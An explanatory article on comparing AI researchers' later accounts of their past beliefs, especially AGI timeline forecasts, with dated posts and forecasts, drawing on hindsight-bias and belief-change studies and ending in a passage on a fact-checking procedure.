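# Checking researchers' accounts of their past AI views against what they wrote at the time

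## Remembered beliefs, dated records and how they can differ

AI researchers often talk about what they used to think. One recalls having expected human-level AI around 2050. Another remembers doubting that language models could ever learn to reason, and a third remembers seeing early on how hard it would be to make a powerful AI system's goals match people's. Many of them also wrote a lot at the time, in dated blog posts, comment threads, forecasts and papers, so a reader can check whether their later descriptions agree with what they wrote.

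A *retrospective account* is a statement someone makes about what they or others believed at an earlier time. A *dated record* is a text, forecast or recording that shows what somebody said at the time and whose date a reader can establish. The two often disagree for mundane reasons. For example, they may use different definitions of "human-level", or the account may be off by a year. A *mismatch* is a difference that remains after someone has aligned the definitions and dates. It can come from ordinary forgetting and does not by itself prove dishonesty.

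It can be hard to tell a remembered belief from a dated record. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, posted in January 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit, lists what the nonprofit's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, has expected since 2013. The entry for August 2021 gives 2029 as his even-odds date for artificial general intelligence. But the quotation supporting it is in the past tense ("When I wrote this story..."), and the same sentence appears again under December 2022. The entry is therefore a later account of what he believed in 2021, probably written in 2022, which is still better evidence than a memory from 2026 would be.

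No study seems to have systematically measured how well AI safety researchers remember their old views. The evidence is a set of cases that were found because someone noticed a discrepancy, so nobody can estimate a general error rate from them.

### Being wrong, changing one's mind and misremembering

Suppose a researcher wrote in 2019 that AI had a 10% chance of writing useful software on its own by 2025, and says today, "I always thought that was fairly likely." The only question here is whether "fairly likely" correctly describes what the researcher thought in 2019. Whether 10% was a good forecast and whether the researcher has since changed their mind are separate questions. People often confuse the three, and a critic who has shown that an old forecast failed may feel that they have also shown that the researcher misremembers it.

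Whether a forecast was right and whether the forecaster remembers it accurately are separate questions. A forecaster can be badly wrong and later report exactly how wrong they were. Another can be right, never waver, and still remember having been much surer than they were. Scoring an old prediction against what happened is *outcome grading*, which doesn't require a retrospective account. A reader can check an account before the outcome is known. If someone describes what they thought in 2018 about the year 2040, a reader can compare that description with what they wrote in 2018 now, fourteen years before anyone can grade the forecast.

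Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to think it was more predictable than it was. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, separate three claims people make: "I said it would happen", "It had to happen" and "I knew it would happen". The first is about what a person said, and researchers test it by comparing the person's recollection with an answer they recorded earlier. The second is about the world, and the third is about the person's own foresight. AI researchers move between all three when they reminisce. "It was obvious by 2020 that bigger models would keep improving" sounds like a memory, but the speaker has not said that they thought so in 2020, so an old post in which they doubted it would not strictly contradict them.

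One reason to check researchers' accounts of their past views is that readers use them to decide whom to believe. The AI Futures Project introduces Kokotajlo on its staff page partly through a scenario he wrote in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which it says has "held up well". Anyone can test that claim against events because the scenario is a dated text. When a researcher says "I saw this coming" without naming a text, the listener has only the researcher's memory to go on.

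The other reason is that researchers learn from their errors only if they know what the errors were. In *Hindsight bias*, Yudkowsky (2007) judges a model by how much probability it gave to what then happened. Someone who gave an outcome 10% and remembers giving it 40% has quadrupled their model's apparent performance and lost much of the evidence that should have made them revise it. Yudkowsky quotes the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who argues that people who underestimate how much the past surprised them test their own rules of thumb very weakly and find little reason to change them. Yudkowsky recommends writing predictions down in advance.

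### What people claim about their old views

Claims about dates are the easiest to check. An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level of capability. Forecasters usually summarise it by its *median*, the date by which they think there is a 50% chance of arrival, or its *mode*, the single most likely date. These can be years apart. For example, a forecaster might give 15% to 2027, then 12%, 10%, 8% and 6% to the next four years, and spread the rest thinly over later decades. Their mode is 2027, but their median is 2031, when the running total first passes 50%. If they say "I thought 2027" in one interview and "I thought 2031" in another, both statements may be true.

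The AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers had compared the modal date in *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025, with later figures of a different kind. Kokotajlo's median did move over those months, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but starting the comparison from the mode makes the shift look bigger.

A forecast date also means little unless the reader knows which event it refers to. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, but forecasters rarely define it in exactly the same way. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used *transformative AI* for AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The AI Alignment Forum's *Transformative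 AI* entry explains that this term is defined by AI's effect on the world, whereas AGI is defined by what a system can do. The definition of transformative AI is also open to interpretation. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says it is far from obvious what a change on the scale of the industrial revolution would amount to, and Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, acknowledges that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it.

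Old and new statements may refer to different milestones, which makes them harder to compare. The AI Futures Project's history gives Eli Lifland, who co-leads its research, a median AGI date of 2060 as of 2021. That figure is based on a sentence about transformative AI, in which Lifland says only that his timelines were "roughly similar" to Karnofsky's. The two milestones might arrive at about the same time, but the source doesn't establish that. Forecasters also keep changing their milestones. In April 2025 the group forecast a "superhuman coder". Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes forecasts for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

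Other dates concern *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and how fast that happens. A person can expect AGI late and a fast takeoff, or AGI early and a slow one, so someone who recalls "I had long timelines" hasn't said what they believed about takeoff.

Claims about *credences* (degrees of belief stated as probabilities, such as "30% by 2040") are about as checkable as claims about dates, as long as the account and the record state the same quantity. They are harder to check when the account converts the original figure into a different one. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, and the AI Futures Project later rendered this as "maybe" a 2070 median. The 30% figure alone does not determine a median. Assuming the same chance of arrival every year, 30% over the 22 years from 2018 implies a median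 of about 2061. If the chance instead falls when early approaches fail, the median could be far later, or there could be none. The project properly hedged its figure, but such hedges tend to be lost when the number is plotted on a graph.

Remembered opinions about a method are hard to check. A researcher may say "I thought that training ever larger language models was a dead end", but at the time they are likely to have written "I'm sceptical that this scales", or to have praised a rival approach without mentioning language models. Somebody then has to judge whether scepticism amounts to "dead end", and reasonable people will disagree. What the researcher chose to work on can help a little, though people also work on things they think are unlikely to succeed.

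Claims about which part of a problem looked difficult are even harder to check. *Alignment* is the problem of making AI systems pursue what humans value or intend. It has many parts, including saying what the goal is, getting a system to adopt it, and finding out whether it has done so. A whole essay about one obstacle doesn't show that its writer thought that obstacle was the hardest, since they may have picked it because it was easy to explain. Years later, the writer may say "I never thought that was the main difficulty" and a critic may cite the essay to disagree, with both quoting it accurately.

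Reasons for changing one's mind are the hardest to check, partly because people forget them so quickly. Lifland says in his entries for both January 2024 and the middle of that year that he forgets why his forecast moved, though he was looking back only about two years. He guesses that the causes were faster progress than he had expected and time spent among people with shorter timelines. A reason written down on the day is better evidence, but it is still the person's own explanation. In February 2025 Kokotajlo attributed his longer timelines mainly to an argument that Lifland and another researcher had been developing. In the same comment he added that it probably persuaded him because events, such as a slowdown in the gains from pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model), had already shaped his intuitions. A dated record can show that he gave this reason, but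 he was unsure himself whether it was the cause.

### The organisations and the archives

Much of the material comes from a fairly small circle, and a few organisations come up repeatedly. One is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It now argues that AI development should stop until someone has solved alignment.

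MIRI's published history is a good example of a retrospective account. It says that Yudkowsky "realized" in 2000–2003 that there would be a problem of aligning AI systems with human values. The word "realized" implies both that he changed his mind and that his new view was correct. The history also attributes beliefs and reasons to "MIRI leadership" as a group, such as greater worry about near-term AI in 2017 and pessimism about MIRI's research by 2020. These are harder to check than one person's beliefs and reasons. According to the history, the word "alignment" came into use more than a decade after the institute took up the problem, so a search for that word in its earliest writings would find nothing even if they discussed the problem.

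Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker. According to GiveWell (2017), it started as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017. It has funded AI safety work since 2015 and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Karnofsky's 2016 definition of transformative AI comes from Open Philanthropy. The AI Futures Project is much younger and smaller. Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, leads it, and its two main publications so far are *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*.

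The richest archive is LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning that Yudkowsky set up in 2009 after three years of writing on the group blog Overcoming Bias. LessWrong lists each user's posts and comments on a page, and readers can sort all posts on the site by age. Posts from the AI Alignment Forum, where safety researchers discuss technical work, also appear on LessWrong automatically. But the archive is incomplete, because moderators can delete comments, and authors with enough standing on the site can delete comments on their own posts, sometimes without leaving a trace.

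The EA Forum does the same job for effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. One user complained in *Why I will not be participating in the draft amnesty* that authors could edit a post or return it to draft but not delete it, and that after a while they could only edit or retract a comment. This permanence is useful to historians, but editing means that a post with an old date can contain newer sentences.

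On the forecasting site Metaculus, questions have written criteria for what counts as a yes, and users enter probabilities they can revise until the question closes. If a forecaster withdraws, their earlier forecasts still count in the site's past community predictions. If they close their account, the site removes their profile and comments from its active database, including any comments that explain what they meant by a number.

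### What someone said and what they believed

Even a perfect archive records only what people said, which may differ from what they believed. People sometimes leave out or simplify part of what they think, speak for an employer, or publish the output of a model they don't fully trust. The AI Futures Project therefore lists its models' results separately from its "all-things-considered" forecasts, which are what its members expect after allowing for the models' flaws. In January 2026, Lifland's own median for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's, while his median for AGI was a year and a half earlier.

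A probability that a user entered on Metaculus in 2018 and never revisited is weak evidence of what they thought in 2020. Metaculus now withdraws a forecast by default once a tenth of the question's lifetime has passed, unless the user updates or reaffirms it. A reaffirmed forecast is much better evidence that the user's belief stayed the same.

The absence of a dated record is even weaker evidence of what someone believed. Kokotajlo began thinking about AGI around 2013, but he and his colleagues found no numerical estimates from before 2018. Their history lists his view in those years as "unknown" and adds that he thought AGI was a plausible possibility within his lifetime. That may well be true, but they found no text that confirms it or counts against it.

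A dated forecast can also be misleading if the forecaster understood the question differently from how it was written. In 2018, Kokotajlo gave 30% on a Metaculus question about human-machine intelligence parity. According to the project, this question might resolve before AI reaches the stricter milestone the project now uses for AGI, and Kokotajlo read the question at the time as something like the stricter one. If so, his 30% was about something closer to that milestone than to the event the question described. But the evidence for how he read it in 2018 appears to be his own recollection, so interpreting the record depends on the memory it was supposed to check.

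## Experiments and follow-up studies on memory for one's own judgments

Psychologists test people's memory for past judgments by recording their answers to a question, later asking them what they said, and comparing the two. They have done this since 1972, mostly with students and sometimes with professional forecasters.

### Forecasts of Nixon's trips in 1972

In February 1972 Richard Nixon was about to visit China, and he was due in Moscow in May. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) used the two trips to test the memories of students in Israel. They listed fifteen possible outcomes for each trip and asked the students to give each one a probability from 0 to 100%. The outcomes included Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once, and the US and the Soviet Union agreeing to a joint space programme.

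After the trips, Fischhoff and Beyth handed out the same list in a different order and, without having warned the students, asked them to repeat the probabilities they had given before. Students who couldn't remember a number were told to give the one they would have chosen on the eve of the trip, so the answers mix real memories with guesses. Finally, the students marked which events they thought had taken place. Their answers often differed from one another and from newspaper reports, so Fischhoff and Beyth compared each student's memory with what that student believed had happened.

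The groups differed in which trip they forecast and how long they waited:

| Trip | Date of forecast | Date of recall | Students who did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 20 February | 5 March | 26 or 29 (both figures appear) |
| China | 20 February | 11 June | 41 |
| Soviet Union | 23 May | 6 June | 26 |
| Soviet Union | 20 February | 11 June | the same 41 |
| Soviet Union | 20 February | about 15 October, by post | 23 |

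Fischhoff and Beyth counted how many of each student's remembered probabilities had moved towards the outcome and how many had moved away from it. About three quarters of the students erred mostly towards the outcome for events they believed had happened, remembering higher probabilities than they had given. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% did, which could easily be chance. For both kinds of event together, the figure was about two thirds.

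The bias was more common after a longer wait, but only for events that students believed had happened. For those events, 67% erred towards the outcome after two weeks and 84% after three to six months (Fischhoff and Beyth's figure, though the postal group waited nearly eight). The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, with a z-score of 1.945 against 1.96. For events that students believed had not happened, the bias was less common after the long wait (51%) than after the short one (64%). Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people may barely notice reports that something failed to happen. They also point out that many observers had expected more from Nixon's trips, so students may have remembered being surprised by what didn't happen.

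To show the size of the shift, they took all the forecasts of, say, 20%, found the median probability that students later remembered giving, and did the same for every other starting value. They then fitted straight lines to these medians. If *x* is the original probability and *y* the median remembered one, both in per cent, the lines are:

- events believed to have happened: *y* = 54 + 0.37*x*
- events believed not to have happened: *y* = 7 + 0.63*x*

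For events that happened, the line converts an original 20% to a remembered 54 + 0.37 × 20 = 61.4%, so students who had called these events unlikely typically remembered calling them more likely than not. For events that didn't happen, an original 20% becomes 19.6%, almost no change. An original 80% becomes about 84% if the event happened and 57% if it didn't.

These lines show group medians, a few of which are based on five or fewer answers. They can't be used to correct one person's memory, since a student who originally said 20% might have remembered 20% or 90%.

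Some of the jump from 20% to 61% may also have nothing to do with knowing the outcome. The students were fairly good forecasters, so most of the events that happened were ones they had generally thought likely. A student who gave such an event 20% had given an unusually low, perhaps careless, answer. If they forgot it and estimated again, they would probably have chosen a higher number even without hearing the news. This objection applies less to the counts of students, because carelessly high answers should fall about as often as carelessly low ones rise.

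The misremembering also made the past look less surprising. Students had given some events a 0% chance, and they later believed that 10% of these had happened. They believed the same of 16% of the events they had put at 5%. When Fischhoff and Beyth repeated the calculation with the remembered probabilities, hardly any of the events below 30% were ones the students believed had happened.

Some students had missed the forecasting session and could only say what they would have predicted. Their answers leaned towards the outcome about as often as those of students who had made forecasts, although Fischhoff and Beyth could compare these answers only with other people's forecasts. Fischhoff and Beyth found little evidence that stating a prediction protects people from this bias. A researcher who once posted a forecast may therefore recall their earlier view no more accurately than one who never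 did, unless they reread the forecast.

### Beliefs that have changed

Predictions about whether Nixon would meet Mao had a clear outcome. Many of the beliefs that AI researchers recall, such as how hard alignment would be, have had no such outcome, and the researcher has changed their mind instead. People misremember these beliefs too. *Consistency bias* is the tendency to remember an earlier belief as closer to one's present belief than it was.

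Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, tested this with the belief that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. They chose the topic partly because they expected few undergraduates to have strong commitments about it. They recruited 128 students who had given fairly firm answers for or against on a nine-point scale. Seven to eleven weeks later, each student read a randomly assigned text of about 1,900 words that argued for one side. The students then stated their present belief and tried to recall their original answer. A second experiment, with 117 students, was nearly the same.

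To put believers and disbelievers on one scale, Wolfe and Williams reversed the believers' scores. In the averages below, 1 is the firmest version of a student's original view, and higher numbers are more moderate:

| Text the student read | Original belief | Belief after reading | Original belief as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, against the student's view | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Experiment 1, for the student's view | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
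| Experiment 2, against the student's view | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Experiment 2, for the student's view | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In the first experiment, students who read a text arguing against their view shifted it by 1.79 points on average. Their memory of their original view shifted 1.35 points in the same direction, about three quarters as far. The proportion was the same in the second experiment. Many of these students didn't realise how much they had changed their minds.

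Reading an opposing text caused only part of the memory error. Wolfe and Williams had picked students with firm answers, and people picked for extreme answers tend to give milder ones when asked again. Even students who read a text that supported their view remembered their original belief as 0.42 points too moderate, in both experiments. Subtracting that leaves about 0.9 points of error from reading an opposing text. Wolfe and Williams found that belief change accounted for almost all of this effect, with students whose beliefs moved further tending to misremember more. Students who remembered the text better were no more accurate about their old beliefs.

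The students also gave their present belief just before trying to recall the old one, which might have biased their recall towards the present belief. Wolfe, Williams and colleagues later varied the order of the two questions and found that the order made no difference.

An older experiment by Goethals and Reckman (1973), which Wolfe and Williams summarise, produced a similar result using group discussions. High school students first gave their views on bussing pupils between districts to racially integrate schools. They then joined small groups whose members all agreed with them, except one person whom the experimenters had planted to argue the opposite. Most students shifted towards the planted person's position. When asked afterwards what they had originally thought, they gave answers closer to their new view than their old one.

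The discussion-group experiments are perhaps the closest to how AI researchers change their minds. Lifland, for example, said he moved to earlier dates partly because he spent time among people with shorter timelines. Someone whose view shifts gradually, over many conversations, has no particular day on which to notice the change.

### "I always thought so" and conversion stories

According to Wolfe and Williams, the psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that people rebuild an old attitude in two steps. They start from what they think now, which is easy to find out, and then apply an assumption about whether this kind of attitude tends to stay the same or change. Someone who assumes stability will conclude that they used to think roughly what they think now. Ross explained the bussing result by proposing that the students assumed their views on the subject were stable, when the experiment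 had just changed them.

People who assume change where there was little should make the opposite error, *exaggerated change*, and remember an earlier belief or state as further from the present one than it was. Michael Conway and Ross demonstrated this in 1984 with a study-skills course that did little for students' grades. Students who took the course later remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, while students on the waiting list did not. People expect a course to improve them, and those who took this one could believe it had by remembering themselves as less skilled beforehand.

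Under Ross's theory, the likely error in a researcher's account of a past view depends on whether they assume the view stayed the same or changed. Suppose someone wrote in 2018 that there was a 40% chance that larger language models would lead to human-level AI, and now puts it at 80%. If they say "I always thought so", they are assuming stability and will probably remember a number above 40%, so a reader should expect the 2018 post to show more doubt than the account suggests. If they say "I used to think that was nonsense, and then I saw GPT-3", they are assuming change and may remember 10%, so the post is likely to show less scepticism than they describe.

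A researcher who says "I always thought so" may be right. If their estimate was already 80% in 2018, assuming their view hasn't changed leads them to the right answer. The claim deserves more suspicion when there are other signs that the person's views have changed, such as a new job or research topic.

Hindsight bias complicates this once the outcome is known. If someone now believes what turned out to be true and says they always did, hindsight bias and consistency bias both push the remembered belief towards the outcome, and a single case cannot show which was responsible. If they say instead that they changed their mind, hindsight bias pulls the remembered old belief towards the outcome while exaggerated change pushes it away, so we can't predict the direction of the error from the theory. Predictions about the 2040s are simpler in one respect. Nobody knows the outcome yet, so the main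 remaining source of error is people's assumptions about whether their views stayed the same or changed. But people still take recent progress as a hint of how things will end.

Together, the two kinds of error can explain a mismatch in either direction, so a reader who sees the old post first can always pick a bias that fits. To test the theory fairly, the reader has to predict from the wording of the account which way it will be wrong before opening the archive. Whether AI researchers err towards stability or change is unknown. LessWrong and similar communities admire people who change their minds, which might encourage conversion stories, but nobody seems to have tested this.

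### What experts remembered about the Soviet Union

The studies described so far used students, who had little reason to care what they had said. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting forecasts from people who studied politics and economics for a living. In 1988 he asked experts to estimate the chance that one-party Communist rule in the Soviet Union would end within five years. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and in 1992 and 1993 he reminded the experts of the question and asked what they had answered.

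The experts remembered their estimates as 31 percentage points higher, on average, than they had been. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report this in their book *Superforecasting*, in a passage reproduced in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “Superforecasting”*. An expert who had said 10% might remember 40% or 50%, and one who had said 20% remembered 70%. The average doesn't show whether most experts were off by about 31 points or a minority were off by much more.

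These experts are more like AI researchers than the students are. The question was in their field, they had thought about it before, and they were recalling answers from four or five years earlier. Their memories were inaccurate even though they knew that Tetlock had asked them in 1988 and presumably knew that he could look up their answers.

Tetlock found the same tendency across his larger project. According to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*, many experts claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had. Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many smaller and sometimes conflicting ideas. Foxes forecast better, were less prone to hindsight bias and learned more from surprises. Tetlock used the odds each expert had stated in advance to calculate how far the expert's beliefs should have moved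 after an unexpected result. Foxes moved about 59% of that distance and hedgehogs 19%.

Hedgehogs misremembered more and learned less. The first may have caused the second, since people who think they were right have nothing to correct, but the causation could also run the other way, or one habit of mind could cause both. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that one hedgehog suggested the bias is an adaptation that unclutters the mind.

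The fox and hedgehog result suggests being more careful with accounts from AI researchers known for one big idea. They are often worth listening to about the idea itself, and they are also the people interviewers most often ask about how they came to it.

### How large the bias is

Psychologists have published more than 800 papers on hindsight bias, by Roese and Vohs's count, and have found it in several cultures and at all ages. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* and found a modest mean effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a typical person who knows the outcome rates it as more likely than about 65% of people who don't know it do.

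Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) had earlier combined 122 studies in *The hindsight bias* and called the overall effect small, with a correlation of 0.17. That is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two analyses roughly agree on the size even though they leave different impressions. They also estimated that the bias might change the decisions of anywhere from nobody to about a quarter of people, depending on the task.

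Many of the experiments in these averages didn't test memory. In a common design, one group learns the outcome and has to answer as if it hadn't, while another group answers without knowing it. The averages also include trivia questions, which produce unusually large effects. For someone checking an AI researcher's memory of a forecast, the Nixon and Soviet studies are more relevant than the overall average, although there are far fewer of them.

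### When a shift is reasonable

It is sometimes reasonable to change a judgment after the event. Fischhoff and Beyth describe an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two red and two blue. The chance that the fifth will be blue is then 50%, and it turns out to be blue. That draw is evidence that the urn contains more blue balls than it seemed to, so it is now reasonable to say that the chance of blue had been higher than 50%. If every mix was equally likely at the start, the revised figure is 4/7, or about 57%.

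A researcher who says "scaling up language models was always likelier to work than I realised" may be reasoning well, because the success of large models is evidence about what was true in 2018. The researcher would be wrong to say "I gave it 57%" after giving it 50%. Roese and Vohs similarly argue that people should use what they learn from an outcome to make present and future decisions, but not to judge what someone could have known earlier.

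Someone who has forgotten a forecast can also have good reason to use the outcome when guessing what it was. Suppose a forecaster gave half of her events an 80% chance and the other half a 20% chance, and was perfectly calibrated, so that 80% of the first group and 20% of the second happened. She learns that one event happened but has forgotten which number she gave it. The chance that it was one of her 80% events is now 80%, so her best guess at the number is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68%. Without knowing the outcome, her best guess would have been 50%.

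Her guesses will be right on average across all the events that happened. But if a critic looks only at an event that surprised her, one to which she had given 20%, her guess of 68% is 48 points too high and looks like serious hindsight bias. The end of Communist rule in the Soviet Union was a surprise of this kind, so some of the 31 points may come from experts who had forgotten their answers and guessed sensibly. The rise of large language models also surprised many AI researchers, and critics tend to look up forecasts about it for that reason.

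Sensible guessing doesn't seem to explain the Nixon results, though. In the example, the forecaster had given 80% to most of the events that happened, and a guess of 68% is too low for those. Most of her errors on events that happened would therefore be downwards, whereas most students' errors were upwards.

### What helps people remember

Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, review several experiments in which participants showed the bias even after being warned about it and asked to avoid it. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, in a text for intelligence analysts, compares such biases to optical illusions, which still work on people who know about them. An AI researcher who begins an account of their past views with "this may be hindsight bias, but" is fairly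 disclosing the risk, though the disclosure probably doesn't make the account more accurate.

The bias disappears when experimenters persuade people that the outcome they heard was false, which shows that the original memory is sometimes recoverable. This method is of little use with AI researchers, because they can't be persuaded that ChatGPT was never released.

A more practical method is to think about how things could have gone differently, which Roese and Vohs call "consider the opposite." They describe a study in which physicians learned which of several diagnoses had proved correct for a patient. Those who had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been true showed less hindsight bias than the others, though still some. Roese and Vohs recommend stopping at two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of ten tend to conclude from the difficulty that nothing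 else could have happened.

Before an interview, a researcher could consider what might have stopped language models from improving after 2019. For example, useful training text might have run out, or larger models might have cost more than anyone would pay. This should make the actual outcome feel less inevitable, but it can't bring back a number the researcher has forgotten.

To recall a past judgment accurately, a person needs a strong enough memory of it or a written record. Bernstein and colleagues explain that most theories treat hindsight bias in memory as a failure in two stages. A person fails to retrieve their old answer, then tries to work out what it was and settles on something too close to the correct answer. For example, someone who guessed that the Eiffel Tower was 100 metres tall, and then learned that it is 324, might remember having guessed 200. A person who retrieves the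 original answer doesn't need to work it out.

Roese and Vohs review a theory that the size of hindsight bias depends on how strong the memory of the original answer is compared with the memory of the correct one. Experiments fit this theory fairly well. The bias grew when participants heard the correct answer three times instead of once, and it shrank when they had a week to forget it. Roese and Vohs add that people remember their original answer better if they thought about the question in more depth. Writing down the reasons for a forecast should therefore help by strengthening the forecaster's memory and leaving a text to reread.

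### From students and political experts to AI researchers

AI researchers should remember some of their past judgments better than the people in these studies did. The students filled in fifteen probabilities in class and presumably thought little more about them. A researcher who spent a month writing an essay on why neural networks would fail, and then defended it in the comments, has a much stronger memory of that view. Wolfe and Williams suspect that some of their students had no settled view about spanking until they filled in the questionnaire. The same may well be true of a researcher who typed a probability into Metaculus one evening, though it can hardly be true of that researcher's main thesis.

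Other differences should make AI researchers' memories worse than the students'. AI researchers often describe what they thought five or ten years ago, while the students had only months to forget. Researchers have also seen evidence of what language models can do almost every working day for years, far longer than the few weeks in which the students heard about Nixon's trip. If repeating the correct answer strengthens the bias, this exposure should make researchers' memories less accurate.

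AI researchers also have good explanations for what happened. Roese and Vohs report that a surprising outcome increases hindsight bias if people find a coherent explanation for it. "Larger models trained on more data get better" is a short and convincing explanation, and it makes the last decade of AI look more predictable than it felt to many people working in it.

Expertise doesn't clearly reduce hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less of it among people familiar with the task. According to Roese and Vohs, Guilbault and colleagues used more recent studies and a stricter definition of expertise and found no relation. Experts who forecast well have less room to exaggerate their success, which could explain why some studies find a benefit. Long-range forecasts about AI provide little of the quick, repeated feedback that would build forecasting skill.

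Reputation is harder to allow for. A student gained nothing by predicting that Nixon would meet Mao, but an AI researcher can gain readers, funding and influence from having been right early. This might encourage researchers to exaggerate their foresight, though in some situations it does the reverse. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who feel responsible for a bad outcome tend to say that nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to say that they knew it would happen. When Benjamin Netanyahu lost Israel's 1999 election, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents did. By the same reasoning, a laboratory head who turned down a promising line of research might remember that it looked hopeless, while an outside critic might remember that its value was obvious.

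In these studies, the experimenters chose the questions and asked everyone to recall all of their answers, whereas AI researchers choose which old beliefs to discuss in interviews and essays. They probably prefer beliefs that make a good story, so even if every story were accurate, the stories together would give a misleading picture of what researchers used to believe.

The direction of the errors is therefore easier to apply to AI researchers than their size. Researchers probably tend to remember being more confident in what later happened than they were, and to misremember more when their views have shifted further without their noticing, but nobody has measured by how much. The older studies do help in judging whether a researcher is being honest. Suppose a researcher remembers giving 50% to something that has since happened, but gave it 30% in a post at the time. For students who had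 originally said 30%, Fischhoff and Beyth's line gives a median remembered probability of 65%, even though nearly all of them were asked within a few months and they had nothing to gain. Ordinary forgetting can easily produce a 20-point error after several years.

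## How to compare a retrospective account with an archive

There seems to be no standard procedure for checking a researcher's memory against an archive, but a checker can put one together from memory experiments, journalists' fact-checking and the work of historians. Much of it involves making decisions before reading the old posts, because someone who has already read them can usually interpret the memory in a way that makes it look either right or wrong.

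### Fixing the claim and recording the memory

The checker starts by writing down what the person claims: whose belief it was, what it was about, when they held it and how confident they were. "We all thought AGI was decades away back then" is vague on all four points, while "In mid-2020 my own median for AGI was about 2050" is specific enough to check. If the person is available, the checker can ask them to fill in the gaps. Otherwise, it is safer to write down and test each reasonable reading, because the verdict often depends on which one is chosen.

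Where possible, the person should answer before looking anything up. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland said that the scenario's timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, and that this median had moved somewhat later by publication. He was right. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post by one of the scenario's co-writers, reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research, had moved from 2027 to 2028 since the previous summer. But Lifland had compiled the group's forecast history only seven months before the interview, so his accuracy is little evidence of how well people remember such things unaided.

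Most accounts come from essays and interviews, where nobody controlled what the person had reread beforehand. The checker can at least note whether the person quotes or links to their old posts. If the checker can ask questions, it helps to ask whether the person remembers the number or is working out what it must have been.

### Collecting and dating the records

Anyone who has posted online for ten years has probably written something that conflicts with almost any later description of their views. A critic looking for a damaging quotation, or an admirer looking for a flattering one, will therefore tend to find it. To avoid this, the checker sets a rule for what to collect before searching. The rule might cover every LessWrong post or comment that the person wrote in 2019 or 2020 containing "AGI", "timelines" or "median", along with their Metaculus forecasts from those years. The checker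 then keeps every result and publishes the search terms. If the person gave a date for AGI of 2035 in March and 2050 in June, the comparison includes both.

A dated page may contain sentences that someone added later. On 25 May 2020 Dominic Cummings, then an adviser to the British government, told a press conference that he had warned of pandemics for years and had written in 2019 about the threat of coronaviruses. His 2019 blog post on pandemics did contain a paragraph about SARS, which a coronavirus causes. But dated copies of the page in the Wayback Machine showed that someone had added the paragraph between 8 and 15 April 2020. Full Fact's *A 2019 Dominic Cummings blog post was recently edited to explicitly mention a coronavirus* dates the edit to 14 April, about six weeks before the press conference.

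*How Wayback Machine and a sitemap file was used to factcheck Dominic Cummings* (Online Journalism Blog, 2020) reports that journalists had checked Cummings's account before his press conference finished. A sitemap is a file that lists a website's pages for search engines, often with the date each page last changed. It can show that a page changed after publication but not what changed, so the checker still needs an older copy, which some sites provide in a public revision history.

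Mirrors, which are copies of a site run by somebody else, can help too. For example, a mirror of the EA Forum dates Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) to 20 December 2025 at 21:15. In that post, he asks for evidence against his own account of what Open Philanthropy used to believe. A mirror may preserve the original wording if it saved the text only once, but it will reproduce any edits if it keeps fetching the latest version.

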